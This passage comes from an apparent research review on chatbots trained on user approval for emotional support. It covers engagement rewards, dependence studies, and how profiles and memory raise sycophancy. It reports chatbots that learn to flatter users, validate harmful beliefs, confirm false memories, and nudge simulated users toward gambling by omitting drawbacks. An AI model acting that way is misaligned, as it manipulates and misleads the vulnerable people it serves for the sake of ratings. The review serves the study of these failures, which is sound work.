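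In the main therapy experiment, conversations also lasted only one turn. Some follow-up tests used longer ones, but each was still a single conversation, so no user could ruminate night after night, come back for more reassurance or find out a week later that the advice had been bad. The experiment is therefore evidence about how training on approval affects the chatbot's replies, not about how those replies affect a person's coping.

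### Training on the approval of real users

Meta has tested this kind of training on a large scale. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can mark a reply with a heart, which they do for about one message in a thousand. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict these hearts and combined it with rewards for helpfulness and safety. They randomly assigned real users to one of three versions of the chatbot, trained with no weight, a small weight or a larger weight on the predicted hearts. Users gave 9.7% more hearts to the small-weight version than to the no-weight version, and 28% more to the larger-weight version.

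The replies became more positive and "bubbly". With too much optimization, the chatbot also began to repeat closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" According to the paper's introduction, helpfulness and safety were maintained, but both scores fell in its experiments, and helpfulness fell further as the weight on hearts increased. Optimizing for hearts conflicted with safety partly because users rarely give a heart to a refusal, even when the chatbot is right to refuse.

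Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they see hearts as a sign of long-term satisfaction. People who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week. But a person who had become dependent on the chatbot would also be active then. The reward was the same for everyone, and the published results are mostly averages, so they can't show whether a small group of users received worse replies.

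In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, whose training included a new reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI said the updated model was "validating doubts, fueling anger" and reinforcing negative emotions, as quoted by the blogger lennxa in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, some of the company's testers had found the model slightly "off", but OpenAI launched it because users in trials had rated it favourably. It withdrew the update after complaints.

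The thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may not have been the only cause. OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* mentions other changes in the same update, including one to memory, and suggests that each may have contributed. The episode still shows that users can, on average, prefer a model that its maker soon decides to withdraw.

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of personalized training with real people. They trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B on ratings that people from many countries had given to chatbot replies in 2023. One copy learned from everybody's ratings together, and the other also learned a vector for each person. Two years after the ratings, 530 of the same people chatted with both models without knowing which was which. They also chatted with the original model and with one that had a description of them in its prompt. One of the four conversations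 was about their emotional wellbeing.

On a scale from 0 to 100, people rated the model trained on pooled ratings 4.3 points above the original and the personalized one 5.8 points above it, so about three quarters of the improvement came without tailoring to the individual. The model with a description in its prompt scored 3.6 points below the original, largely because its replies were shorter. The two trained models kept a similar advantage in the conversations about wellbeing, a topic that wasn't in the training data.

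An LLM judge scored the trained models 0.5 points higher than the others on a ten-point scale for sycophancy, and 0.6 points higher on relationship-seeking, which means behaving like a friend rather than a tool. People liked both traits. After controlling for reply length, each additional point of sycophancy went with a rating about 2 points higher. The increase for being specific was larger, at about 5 points.

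These changes are modest compared with a chatbot recommending drugs. But Kirk and colleagues trained their models only once, on ratings from ordinary conversations, while Williams and colleagues repeated the cycle and made sure some users rewarded harmful replies. The comparison of traits also combines the two trained models, so it doesn't show whether the personal vectors made replies more sycophantic. Williams and colleagues expect separate models for each user to make targeting worse. Kirk and colleagues' averages neither confirm nor refute this, because they don't show what happened to the few people who most rewarded agreement.

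*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) takes a more favourable view of personalization, arguing that a shared reward already fails people whose tastes differ from the majority's, and that developers can manage the risk of manipulation by adapting to each person only within safety limits that apply to everyone. This is a position paper, not an experiment. Such limits should work best where the harm is easy to describe in advance, as with a rule against encouraging drug use. It is much harder to write a rule that lets a model comfort Ines after a quarrel but not when comfort has become part of the problem.

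### When the chatbot changes the preferences that score it

A chatbot can change a person's preferences as well as learn them, though the discussion so far has treated them as fixed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes this influence by letting the reward depend on the person's state of mind, including their beliefs and emotions, which the system's actions can alter.

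Suppose Ines isn't sure what her friend thinks of her. The chatbot can either ask what else might explain her friend's outburst or agree that the friend despises her. How Ines rates the reply depends on what she believes at the time.

| Ines's state of mind | Reply that looks for another explanation | Reply that agrees the friend despises her |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unsure | +2 | −1 |
| Convinced that the friend despises her | −2 | +3 |

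Suppose for simplicity that one reply agreeing with her convinces her for good. If the chatbot looks for another explanation every evening, she stays unsure and its total after n evenings is 2n. If it agrees every evening, it scores −1 on the first and 3 on each one after that, for a total of 3n − 4. The totals are equal after four evenings. Over any longer period, a system that maximizes the sum of her ratings does better by convincing her.

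Ines would judge this outcome differently at the start and end of the month. At the end she will approve, because she is now convinced. If the system uses only her preferences from the first evening, it will keep looking for other explanations, but only because she happened to be unsure that evening. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Charlie, whose therapy chatbot has a reward model fitted to his current preferences. If he approves of unhealthy ways of thinking at that point, the chatbot may go on encouraging them, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Refitting the reward model later may not help, because by then the chatbot has helped to keep his preferences the same.

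Developers could train a system to maximize only the next rating. In Ines's case this removes the incentive to agree, since agreeing lowers the first evening's rating by a point. But some harmful influence is rewarded immediately. Carroll and colleagues use the example of clickbait, which gets a click today but leaves people disappointed with the site later.

Forbidding all influence would also rule out much of what makes support useful. The same numbers could apply to a chatbot that urges Ines to write to her friend, advice she resents on the first evening and is grateful for afterwards. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find that each either allows undesirable influence or is too cautious. Under the strictest, a system may behave only in ways that every version of the person would consider at least as good as having no system. In some of their examples, the only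 policy that meets this standard is to do nothing.

This is a theoretical argument with invented examples, but Williams and colleagues tested a similar situation in one of their settings. Simulated users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as gambling, and those who did had a good experience, which could raise their later ratings. The chatbot learned to nudge users into it, for example by leaving out the drawbacks. The experimenters acknowledge that the good outcomes they arranged for the harmful choice are unrealistic. They also tried training over as many as ten turns, which would give a chatbot more opportunity to influence its users, but training was too unstable at that length, and harmful behaviour didn't increase much compared with one or two turns.

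There is a little evidence from real users. Kirk and colleagues showed participants the descriptions of good AI behaviour that the participants had written two years earlier, in 2023. 92% agreed that the descriptions still reflected their preferences, even though the share using chatbots daily had risen from 5% to 32%. But the descriptions were general, and participants hadn't spent those two years using a chatbot trained on their own ratings.

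Kirk and colleagues found that, within single conversations, a more sycophantic reply predicted a slightly more agreeable message from the person, and a more agreeable message predicted a more sycophantic reply. When GPT-4o simulated the same people, the chatbot instead became less sycophantic after an agreeable message. An experiment with only simulated users would have missed this mutual escalation.

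## Dependence on the system over weeks and months

A chatbot trained on approval may become warmer and more agreeable. Dependence on it takes weeks or months to develop, so researchers have to follow the same people over time. Several groups have done so with real users, but none of the chatbots they studied learned from each participant's own ratings. The evidence therefore concerns how a chatbot's replies affect people later, not how a personalized reward affects the replies.

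### How researchers measure dependence

Heavy use alone doesn't show dependence. One person may spend an hour a day with the chatbot on job applications and not mind when it is down, while another may use it for five minutes a night and be unable to sleep without it.

Researchers therefore ask about more than time spent with a chatbot. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used one scale for emotional dependence, which covers distress at being separated from the chatbot and feeling a need for it, and another for problematic use, which covers excessive or compulsive use with bad consequences. The study also measured loneliness separately from time with other people, since people can feel lonely in company. Other researchers have asked people whether they want to keep using a chatbot, or whom they would rather talk to next time.

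All of these measures can mislead. People want to keep using anything useful, and they can be a little sad when something pleasant ends. Losing contact with other people is a more serious sign, but it is hard to report because Ines may not notice that she is calling people less.

### A month with a warmer or colder chatbot

The most informative experiment is by Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. (Kirk also led PRISM-X.) They varied how much a chatbot behaved like a friend by means of a *steering vector*, a list of numbers added to a language model's internal activations as it writes:

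new activations = normal activations + λ × steering vector

They trained the vector on pairs of replies, one that sought a relationship with the user and one that avoided it. With λ at +1, the chatbot joked, claimed feelings and life experience, and took an interest in the person. At −1 it was formal and distant, and at 0 it behaved as usual. A prompt could have produced similar styles, but users can persuade a chatbot to drop a prompted style. In tests, asking the steered model to act more like a tool barely changed its behavior.

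The 2,028 participants were UK adults, chosen to match the census by age, gender and race. For four weeks they talked to Llama 3.1 70B for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of five values of λ, either emotional topics or debates about UK policy, and a chatbot with or without memory of earlier conversations. The table gives differences in points on scales from 0 to 100, except in the last row.

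| Outcome | Relationship-seeking compared with relationship-avoiding | Emotional compared with political topics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Engaging | +7.4 | No significant difference |
| Likeable | +5.4 | +2.1 |
| Helpful | No significant difference | −4.3 |
| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 | +3.5 |
| Reliance on the chatbot | +2.7 | +8.6 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 | +6.7 |
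| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | +7.5 |
| Emotional health after the month (standard deviations) | No significant difference | −0.06 |

Relationship-seeking chatbots also left people 6.0 points sadder when the week's conversations ended, which was the main measure of attachment. The large effect of emotional topics on reliance is less worrying than it looks, because the study measured reliance by asking whether people had used the chatbot's information or advice and had wanted to discuss problems with it between sessions. People have less reason to do either when the conversation is a debate about UK policy.

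Liking and attachment moved in different directions over the month. In the first session, people found the relationship-seeking chatbots 11 points more engaging than the others. By the twentieth, the difference had shrunk to 4 points, partly because people had come to find the colder ones more engaging. Sadness at the end of the week rose by about 2 points a week on average, and slightly faster with warmer chatbots. Most of that rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access.

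Kirk and colleagues describe this as "wanting" separating from "liking", which is known from research on addiction. They sorted participants by whether their wanting and liking had risen or fallen, and found that 23% liked the chatbot less while growing sadder about the end of the week's chats. About one more person showed this pattern for every 23 given a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one. The difference was one more person for every 11 when they compared relationship-seeking chatbots on emotional topics with relationship-avoiding ones on politics.

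They call the pattern a signal of dependency formation, which is a strong term given how they measured it. The sorting counts any rise or fall, however slight, and they measured wanting with a single question asked four times. People could be in this group without having tried and failed to stop.

In a behavioural test at the end, participants could spend extra unpaid time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. The odds of doing so were about twice as high as in a separate group of 1,506 people who had talked to it only once. But people also said goodbye fairly often to the coldest chatbot, and the overall difference between warm and cold chatbots was not significant.

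The month of conversations did little for people's wellbeing. Relationship-seeking chatbots improved mood just after a chat slightly more than the other chatbots did, by 2.5 points, but this benefit shrank over time. They had no detectable effect on emotional health (depression, anxiety and general wellbeing) or social health (mainly loneliness and contact with others). People assigned emotional topics were very slightly worse off at the end than those assigned politics, but no worse off than people who had talked to the chatbot only once. Talking about feelings for a month seems to have been unhelpful rather than harmful, although the researchers didn't randomize people between the emotional-topics group and the group that chatted once.

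Only 8% of participants used AI for company weekly before the trial, so the averages are weak evidence about people already in difficulty. The steering vector increased sycophancy as well as warmth. Over a somewhat wider range of λ than the trial used, the model's score on sycophancy tests rose from 37% to 89%. Some of the apparent effect of friendliness could therefore come from the model agreeing with users more.

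### What memory did in the same trial

The memory condition is the closest anyone has come to testing personalization over a month. GPT-4o summarized each conversation, covering the person's circumstances, preferences and feelings, and any advice the chatbot had given. The summaries went into the chatbot's prompt with an instruction to use them. When asked whether the chatbot seemed to remember earlier conversations, people rated it 83.6 out of 100 with memory and 33.0 without.

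Memory made no significant difference to how engaging, likeable or helpful people found the chatbot, or to their emotional or social health. People whose chatbot had memory saw it as slightly more of a friend (3.0 points) and saw AI in general as slightly more conscious (4.5 points). Kirk and colleagues report some improvement in how people felt about the relationship but describe the effects as mostly null. They suggest that a warm manner already creates an illusion of being known. Among people whose chatbot had no memory, those with a relationship-seeking one rated it 13 points more personalized than the others did.

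This is mildly reassuring about memory, but it doesn't settle the question about rewards, because the chatbot in the trial wasn't trained to use its memories to get higher ratings.

### Choosing a chatbot or a person

Dependence can also begin with a change in whom people turn to. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they would rather discuss a recent emotional experience with an AI or with another participant. They then assigned partners at random, so many people didn't get the kind they wanted. Participants talked by text for five minutes, knowing which kind of partner they had. Across two experiments, one with GPT-4o and one with Claude Opus 4.6, about two thirds of the 944 people who shared an experience had preferred the AI.

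People who wanted the AI and got it were the most satisfied. On a seven-point scale, they rated the conversation 1.2 to 1.3 points higher than people who talked to a person did. People who wanted a person but got the AI rated it about as highly as others rated their human partners, though they were slightly more satisfied. An LLM judge rated the AI's replies equally empathetic whether or not the person had asked for an AI, so the difference probably came from what people expected. If Ines gives a reply five stars partly because she was in the mood for a chatbot, her rating could easily train the reward model to overvalue the reply's wording.

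Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether they would choose an AI or a human stranger for their next emotional experience. Of those who had talked to the AI, 70.1% chose the AI, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. Shi and colleagues conclude that such choices are path-dependent, meaning that one experience with a kind of partner makes people more likely to choose that kind again.

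The difference between the groups seems to come mostly from the human conversations. Among people who talked to the AI, preference for it rose only about two points, from about 68% before the chat. Among those who talked to a person, preference for the AI fell from about 62% to 45.5%. The comparison isn't exact, because the first question offered "another participant" and the second "a human stranger". People also found their human partner much less judgmental than they had expected, which fits the suggestion by Varadarajan and colleagues that people who confide in a chatbot miss chances to learn this.

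The alternative here was a stranger, who might be less appealing than a sister or a close friend. These are also stated intentions, and the researchers didn't observe whom anyone turned to later.

### One trial reported in two papers

Shi and colleagues also report a 28-day study of 981 people, run with OpenAI. Fang and colleagues had already reported different outcomes from the same trial in 2025, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence. Participants talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice, and to either text or one of two voices.

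Before and after, participants said whom they would choose for talking about personal issues. They could pick both an AI and a person.

| Assigned topics | Chose AI, before and after | Chose a person, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Personal | 31.6%, 43.2% | 82.6%, 72.3% |
| Free choice | 24.9%, 34.4% | 80.5%, 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2%, 19.0% | 83.1%, 81.6% |

Preferences moved toward AI almost as much in the free-choice group as in the personal-topic group, although only about one in ten free-choice conversations was mainly emotional support. This contradicts the abstract's claim that preferences shifted only when conversations turned personal. However, only the personal-topic group had a clearly larger fall in choosing a person than the non-personal group.

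The dependence scale gave a different picture. In the analysis by Fang and colleagues, people with personal topics ended the month slightly *less* emotionally dependent than those with a free choice, and slightly lonelier. So the group whose preferences moved furthest toward AI wasn't the one that reported needing it most. A person can decide that a chatbot is a reasonable place to take a problem without becoming distressed when it is unavailable. (This analysis adjusted for daily time spent, which itself differed between the groups, so it is no longer a purely randomized comparison.)

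The chatbot's behaviour was also associated with the shift. When its rate of validating a person's feelings was one standard deviation higher, the odds that the person would choose AI at the end were about twice as high. Validation may not have caused this, because people who confide more also give a chatbot more feelings to validate.

Both papers exclude people who skipped too many of the daily chats or hardly used the chatbot. This leaves out those who lost interest, so the remaining participants may seem more attached than typical users. Neither paper includes a group without a chatbot, so the results don't show how people would have changed over a month without one.

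### Whether loneliness comes first

In the same trial, people who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended up lonelier, more dependent and less sociable than those who spent less, even after Fang and colleagues adjusted for their starting levels. This doesn't establish that the chatbot caused the differences, because participants chose how long to talk beyond the required five minutes. Suppose Ines's friend cuts off contact in the second week. Ines becomes lonelier and so talks to the chatbot for longer. She will appear in the data as a heavy user who became lonelier, although losing her friend caused both changes. Adjusting for her loneliness on the first day doesn't help, since she lost her friend after that.

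Users often describe being lonely before they came to depend on a chatbot. In the online discussions analyzed in *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026), many people described turning to a chatbot when their existing support felt insufficient. A participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) was sad to be venting to an AI "because it feels like I have no one else". In the same research, people who had got used to a companion's attention could be hurt when its behaviour changed. Loneliness and dependence don't always rise together. According to *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026), Liu and colleagues identified a group of companion users they call "satisfied dependents", who reported less loneliness but more problematic use.

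Surveys that follow people over time can show which change comes first. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained AI companionship predicts lower wellbeing through reduced human contact. Folk and Dunn's 2026 article in *Psychological Science* examines whether AI companionship and loneliness each predict the other. Such studies are better than one-time surveys, but an event like the end of Ines's friendship can still increase both loneliness and AI companionship.

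In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and blocked the sites in their browsers. Compared with the one-day group, the two-week group became a little less lonely (0.10 standard deviations) and saw people in person more often (0.18). Two weeks after the ban ended, they were still less lonely. Their emotional state and general wellbeing didn't change detectably.

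The effect on loneliness was larger for people with older accounts, but it was unrelated to how much time they spent with AI each day. This is another reason not to treat minutes as a measure of dependence. The trial also provides some evidence about how hard it is to stop using AI. Among those who finished it, 81% of the two-week group stayed off AI completely, for a bonus of $80. However, everyone had agreed beforehand to give up AI for money, so people unwilling to try never took part.

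The participants mostly used ChatGPT for practical tasks, and only about 3% of their conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. Some said that during the ban they had asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas. The result therefore tells us more about AI replacing small everyday contacts than about emotional support. More of the one-day group also dropped out (26% compared with 14%). Everyone knew which group they were in, so some of the small improvement may reflect what people expected from a break.

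There is also evidence that companion chatbots are not inherently addictive. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for three weeks. Four weeks later, the word games were more habit-forming than the companion.

### Rewards based on satisfaction or return visits

In the UK trial, the warm chatbot led the cold one by 11 points after one conversation, but two thirds of that lead was gone a month later. Developers usually collect preferences from single conversations, so a reward model fitted to those preferences will overestimate how much people keep liking a friendly manner, as Kirk and colleagues point out. A personalized reward model fitted to Ines's first few choices would preserve her enthusiasm from the first week, but one that kept learning and gave more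 weight to her recent ratings could correct the overestimate.

Rewarding return visits creates a different problem. If Ines belongs to the 23% who like the chatbot less but mind losing it more, her ratings will fall while she keeps coming back, and the system will reward those visits. The UK trial can't show how often this would happen, because participants were paid to complete a set schedule.

Using both signals together may not help much. On average, liking, attachment and the wish for future AI companionship all peaked at a moderately friendly setting (λ of about 0.5). More extreme friendliness put people off. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was already at about 0.3. A developer who adjusted friendliness to please the average user would therefore end up near the setting that produces the most attachment. A personalized reward could find the level each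 user likes best, but nobody has tested whether liking and attachment also peak together within one person.

Star ratings and visits don't measure what happens away from the chatbot. If Ines stops phoning her sister, both may stay the same. To find out, the developer would have to ask her, or see whether she starts phoning again when she takes a break from the chatbot.

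## How user profiles and memory increase sycophancy

A chatbot can become more agreeable without any new training if its prompt includes a profile of the user or memories of earlier conversations. Three recent studies compared replies to the same messages with and without this information. None used a personalized reward model.

### Acknowledging a feeling and endorsing a judgment

Suppose three weeks after the quarrel Ines blocks her friend's number and tells the chatbot, "I was right to cut her off." The chatbot could acknowledge that the phone call hurt her. Because her profile records that she dislikes being told what to do, it could also adapt its tone, for instance by asking a gentle question. Or it could tell her she was right.

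Only the endorsement can be sycophantic, and only if Ines's judgment is unsupported. Agreeing with her may be correct if the friend has belittled her for years. But if the chatbot has information about only one phone call, it has no good grounds for telling her she was right or wrong.

The Meta study *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) bases its measure of sycophancy on this distinction. The study first labels the user's claim, for example as valid, invalid, unsupported or contested. An LLM judge then places the reply on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. A reply counts as *inappropriate agreement* if it fails to challenge a claim that needed correction or qualification, but not for sympathetic language alone.

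In one example, a tenant's daughter has fallen ill after the landlord ignored black mould for six months. The tenant plans to open several accounts to destroy the landlord's online ratings. Both sample replies express sympathy. The good one tells the tenant that the anger makes sense, but distinguishes an honest warning to other tenants from fake reviews. The sycophantic one treats the plan as simply telling people what happened.

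A chatbot can also endorse a judgment without expressing an opinion. If Ines asks for help telling their mutual friends how badly she was treated, and the chatbot writes the message without comment, it has accepted her account of the quarrel. The Meta measure is also designed to catch such silent agreement.

### Advice with and without a memory of the user

Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) used real conversations in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. For two weeks, 38 students in the United States asked a chatbot based on GPT 4.1 Mini their everyday questions, sending an average of 90 messages each.

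The researchers then took ten disputes from "Am I the Asshole", a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and others judge who was at fault. In all ten, the forum had blamed the poster. ChatGPT rewrote the posts as short questions about a conflict with a friend, most ending with some version of "Was I wrong?" In one, a cancelled flight strands two friends at an airport for 17 hours. One has no visa and has to stay in a noisy area without seats, while the other leaves for a free hotel room.

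Five models first answered these questions with no information about the user. They then answered with a student's whole conversation history in the prompt, and with a *memory profile*, a language model's summary of the student's personality based on that history. A reply counted as sycophantic if GPT-4o judged that it didn't suggest the person asking had done anything wrong.

| Model | Sycophantic replies with no context | Change with a memory profile | Change with the conversation history |
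| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +45 | +12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +33 | +2 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +16 | +4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | No significant change | +25 |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

The paper gives the changes as percentages, but they come from a linear regression on a yes-or-no outcome, so they are percentage points. The regression also includes the students' gender and politics, so adding 45 to 30 gives only a rough idea of the resulting rate. The Llama figures are the least reliable, because long contexts often made that model produce gibberish and the researchers excluded 38% of the histories.

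In three models, a short user profile had a much larger effect than the full history it summarized. One likely reason is that the prompt with the profile also told the model to base its reply on the user's personality traits, while the prompt with the history did not. Jain and colleagues suggest that the instruction may matter more than the information, but they didn't test a profile without the instruction.

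Two other results suggest that information about a student doesn't fully explain the models' sycophancy. Students rated how accurately Claude and GPT 4.1 Mini had described their personalities, and these ratings had no significant relationship with sycophancy. Adding conversations that contained nothing about the user also raised sycophancy, by 5 points in GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 in Gemini and 15 in Llama. For these models, some of the apparent effect of a personal history may come from having any long conversation in the prompt.

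A weakness of the measure is that it relies on Reddit users' verdicts on the original posts, while the models received versions of at most 100 words, with conflicts between partners turned into conflicts between friends. In one version, someone who gets home at 5:30 asks whether it is wrong to want quiet when a friend's guests stay until seven. Many people would say it isn't, so some of the "sycophantic" replies may be fair answers. This makes the rates in the second column hard to interpret, but it doesn't explain why the rates changed when the profile was added, because the questions stayed the same.

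The quarrels in the Reddit test weren't the students' own, although the histories were. The students did rate replies in a second test, which covered explanations of US policies. Adding the history made no significant difference overall to how closely an explanation matched a student's political views. When the model had inferred those views accurately, however, the history brought the explanations closer to them by a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. The equivalent in emotional support would be to retell the quarrel from Ines's side without telling her she was right, which neither version of the Reddit test would reliably detect.

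### A profile that matches the question

Bhattacharjee and colleagues used many more messages, but none came from real users. Their test set, SycoDrift, has 3,298 messages that Claude 4.5 Opus wrote in the voices of 953 invented people. They instructed Claude to tempt a chatbot into validating a false, harmful or distorted claim. For example, a student whose college application is due in three days has built the essay around a doubtful statistic and asks whether this is the right approach.

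Fourteen models answered each message under 13 conditions. The table shows how some of these conditions changed the rate of inappropriate agreement, which averaged about 22% with no added context. Each long conversation was about 32,000 tokens, or more than 20,000 words.

| What the prompt contained before the message | Change in percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| One-paragraph profile of the person | +6.97 |
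| Profile of a very different person | +0.35 (not significant) |
| Long conversation about maths, science and coding | −1.45 |
| The person's own long conversation history | +1.70 |
| Another person's long conversation history | +2.2 |
| The person's profile, then the technical conversation | +2.42 |
| The person's profile, then their own history | +3.53 |

The profile had its largest effect when it came right before the message. After a long technical conversation, it added only 3.87 points to that conversation's effect, and after the person's own history it added 1.82. The text in between may have weakened the profile's influence, or the history may already have contained the same information. Either way, someone who opens a new chat every night, as Ines might, would be in the condition with the largest effect each time.

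The matching profile increased inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, but by very different amounts. The rise was 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini and 0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus, which almost never agreed inappropriately with or without a profile. In the student study, GPT 5.1 showed no significant change. The results for Opus and GPT 5.1 suggest that a chatbot can use a profile without becoming much more sycophantic.

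The person's wording affected the rate more than the profile did. Without any added context, the average rate was 34% when people signalled that they didn't want disagreement and 14% when they invited criticism. Ines's "I was right to cut her off" is closer to the first kind of message, whatever her profile contains.

The researchers had language models score how strongly each profile suggested that the person likes agreement. Profiles that suggested this raised the odds of inappropriate agreement only slightly more than other profiles did, so revealing this preference seems to explain little of a profile's effect. Deleting "likes to feel supported" from Ines's profile might therefore do little to reduce sycophancy. But the comparison was observational and used invented people, so it is weak evidence about what would happen if a developer edited a real profile.

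The overall rates are probably somewhat too high. Three of the researchers labelled 299 replies, and the LLM judge agreed with the majority on 92% of them. In all 24 disagreements, the judge had flagged a reply that the human majority considered acceptable. The same judge scored every condition, so its over-flagging should affect the differences between conditions less than the rates.

The profile effect is also unlikely to be the same size in ordinary use. Claude wrote each message to exploit something about the person it was written for, and invented people express their preferences more clearly than real people do. Bhattacharjee and colleagues expect the effect to be smaller in natural conversations. They also turned off the models' extended reasoning, which might have made the effect larger or smaller.

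### Why 45 points and 7 points are not alike

Both studies tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose sycophancy rose by 45 points on the Reddit disputes but only by about 2 points on SycoDrift. This difference must come largely from the tests, so the results don't show that profiles had six times as much effect in one study as in the other.

The student study's judge checks whether a reply suggests any wrongdoing by the user, while the Meta study's judge checks whether it sufficiently challenges an unsupported claim. Suppose the chatbot tells Ines that it was understandable to block her friend, but that one phone call is a weak reason to end a long friendship. The Meta judge would probably accept this as a qualification, but the student study's judge might count the reply as sycophantic if it saw no suggestion that Ines had done something wrong. If the chatbot instead tells her that she could have been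 kinder about it, but that her friend clearly despises her, the student study's judge would pass the reply because it suggests some wrongdoing, even though it endorses the belief that is doing Ines the most harm.

The profiles also differed. The students' profiles described personality and came with an instruction to use it, while those in SycoDrift were general descriptions of invented people, without that instruction. Both studies found that a profile can increase agreement, by amounts that vary greatly between models, but neither provides a figure that a developer could apply to a support chatbot.

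### Systems that retrieve memories

Many chatbots use a memory system that searches stored material about the user and adds to the prompt only what seems related to the current message. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested four such systems with 1,700 questions based on long simulated dialogues for 20 users.

One hundred of these questions test whether a chatbot automatically takes the user's side in a moral or social dilemma. An LLM judge scored the replies, and a score of 100 meant the chatbot fully resisted doing so.

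| Model | Score without memory | Scores with the four memory systems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83 | 43 to 51 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 88 | 56 to 67 |
| Qwen3-32B | 94 | 50 to 60 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 55 to 61 |

These scores are more useful here than the paper's headline result, a drop of 26% to 61% in overall performance, because that result also covers repetitive answers and needless references to the user's life. Fewer than a quarter of the questions concern sycophancy.

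Another 200 questions tested whether a chatbot goes along with a user's false memory. GPT-4o-mini's score fell from 68 without memory to between 22 and 27 with memory. Ines might write, "As I told you, she has done this to me before," though she never told it that. If the chatbot confirms it, a single bad phone call starts to look like part of a pattern, and the chatbot's record of their conversations seems to prove it.

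The memory systems often retrieved material unrelated to the question. The researchers also found that the models gave retrieved memories more than twice as much attention, relative to their length, as the question itself. Attention here means the weights a language model computes for different parts of its input. The high weights make it plausible that memories reduce the question's influence on the response, but they don't prove that this caused the agreement.

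Hu and colleagues also tried to correct the problem after the chatbot retrieved memories but before it replied, for instance by prompting the model to check whether each memory was relevant. The most effective methods improved the overall score by up to 20%, but often made the chatbot up to 8.5% worse at using memories when it should. Methods that preserved this ability improved the score by at most 6.7%.

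All three studies used histories fixed in advance, so they did not test whether the problem builds up over successive conversations. If the chatbot endorses Ines's judgment tonight, the memory system might store a note that she "ended a friendship with someone who mistreated her". Tomorrow the chatbot would receive this note as background about her life, with no sign that it came from one side of a quarrel. It could then agree with Ines because it had agreed with her before. How often this happens is unknown, and measuring it would require an experiment that updates the memory after each conversation.

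### How much agreement do people reward?

Training may make a model agreeable even before memory is added. The usual explanation is that people prefer replies that agree with them, and training on their approval passes this preference on to the model. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether people have this preference, using three datasets of human choices between replies. For each dataset, they subtracted the share of comparisons in which people chose the less agreeable reply from the share in which people chose the more agreeable one.

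| Collection | Who chose | All claims | Invalid claims about morals or relationships |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HH-RLHF | Crowd workers | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public comparison site | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is weak, and in all three collections the two replies were most often equally agreeable. Much of the preference was for agreeing with valid claims, which is appropriate. When the researchers counted only inappropriate agreement, the gaps shrank to between 0.1 and 2.3 points.

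The last column is more worrying for emotional support. A reward model trained on Chatbot Arena could easily learn to side with people who are in the wrong in a quarrel, while one trained on Community Alignment might learn a slight tendency to do the opposite. The cause of this difference is unclear because the collections had different users, questions and instructions. The researchers didn't train any models on the data.

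These averages could also hide a few people who strongly prefer agreement, so they are less reassuring for personalized training than for ordinary training.

### Rubrics and training for warmth

Developers often replace human raters with an LLM judge that follows a *rubric*, a written description of a good reply. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether a rubric about a desirable quality can accidentally reward sycophancy. They chose 20 values from about 3,600, including empathy, supportiveness and social harmony, because these tended to make a judge favour sycophantic replies. Claude Opus then wrote two rubrics for each value, one emphasizing it and one emphasizing its opposite.

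The instructions to Claude didn't mention sycophancy, but some of the rubrics rewarded it. The supportiveness rubric favored replies that "validate their views" and penalized those that challenged the user's position. It could instead have rewarded replies that comfort users while staying honest about their claim.

The researchers then trained separate copies of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on the 40 rubrics. After 1,000 steps, the copies trained on the emphasized values agreed inappropriately 39.88% of the time, while those trained on the opposites did so 36.93% of the time. This gap of 2.95 points had grown throughout training, from 0.34 points after ten steps. For supportiveness alone, it reached almost six points. A copy trained with a neutral judge scored 37.89%, so emphasizing the values raised the rate by only about two points compared with neutral training.

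With 20 randomly chosen values, the differences went in both directions. The experiment shows that a well-meant rubric can make a model more sycophantic, but not that most do. PereGRM, the reward model for personalized empathy, has an LLM judge write new criteria for every user and message. A criterion such as "makes her feel that her decision was respected" could end up rewarding endorsement in the same way, and a developer would have thousands of criteria to check instead of 20. Nobody appears to have run this test on PereGRM.

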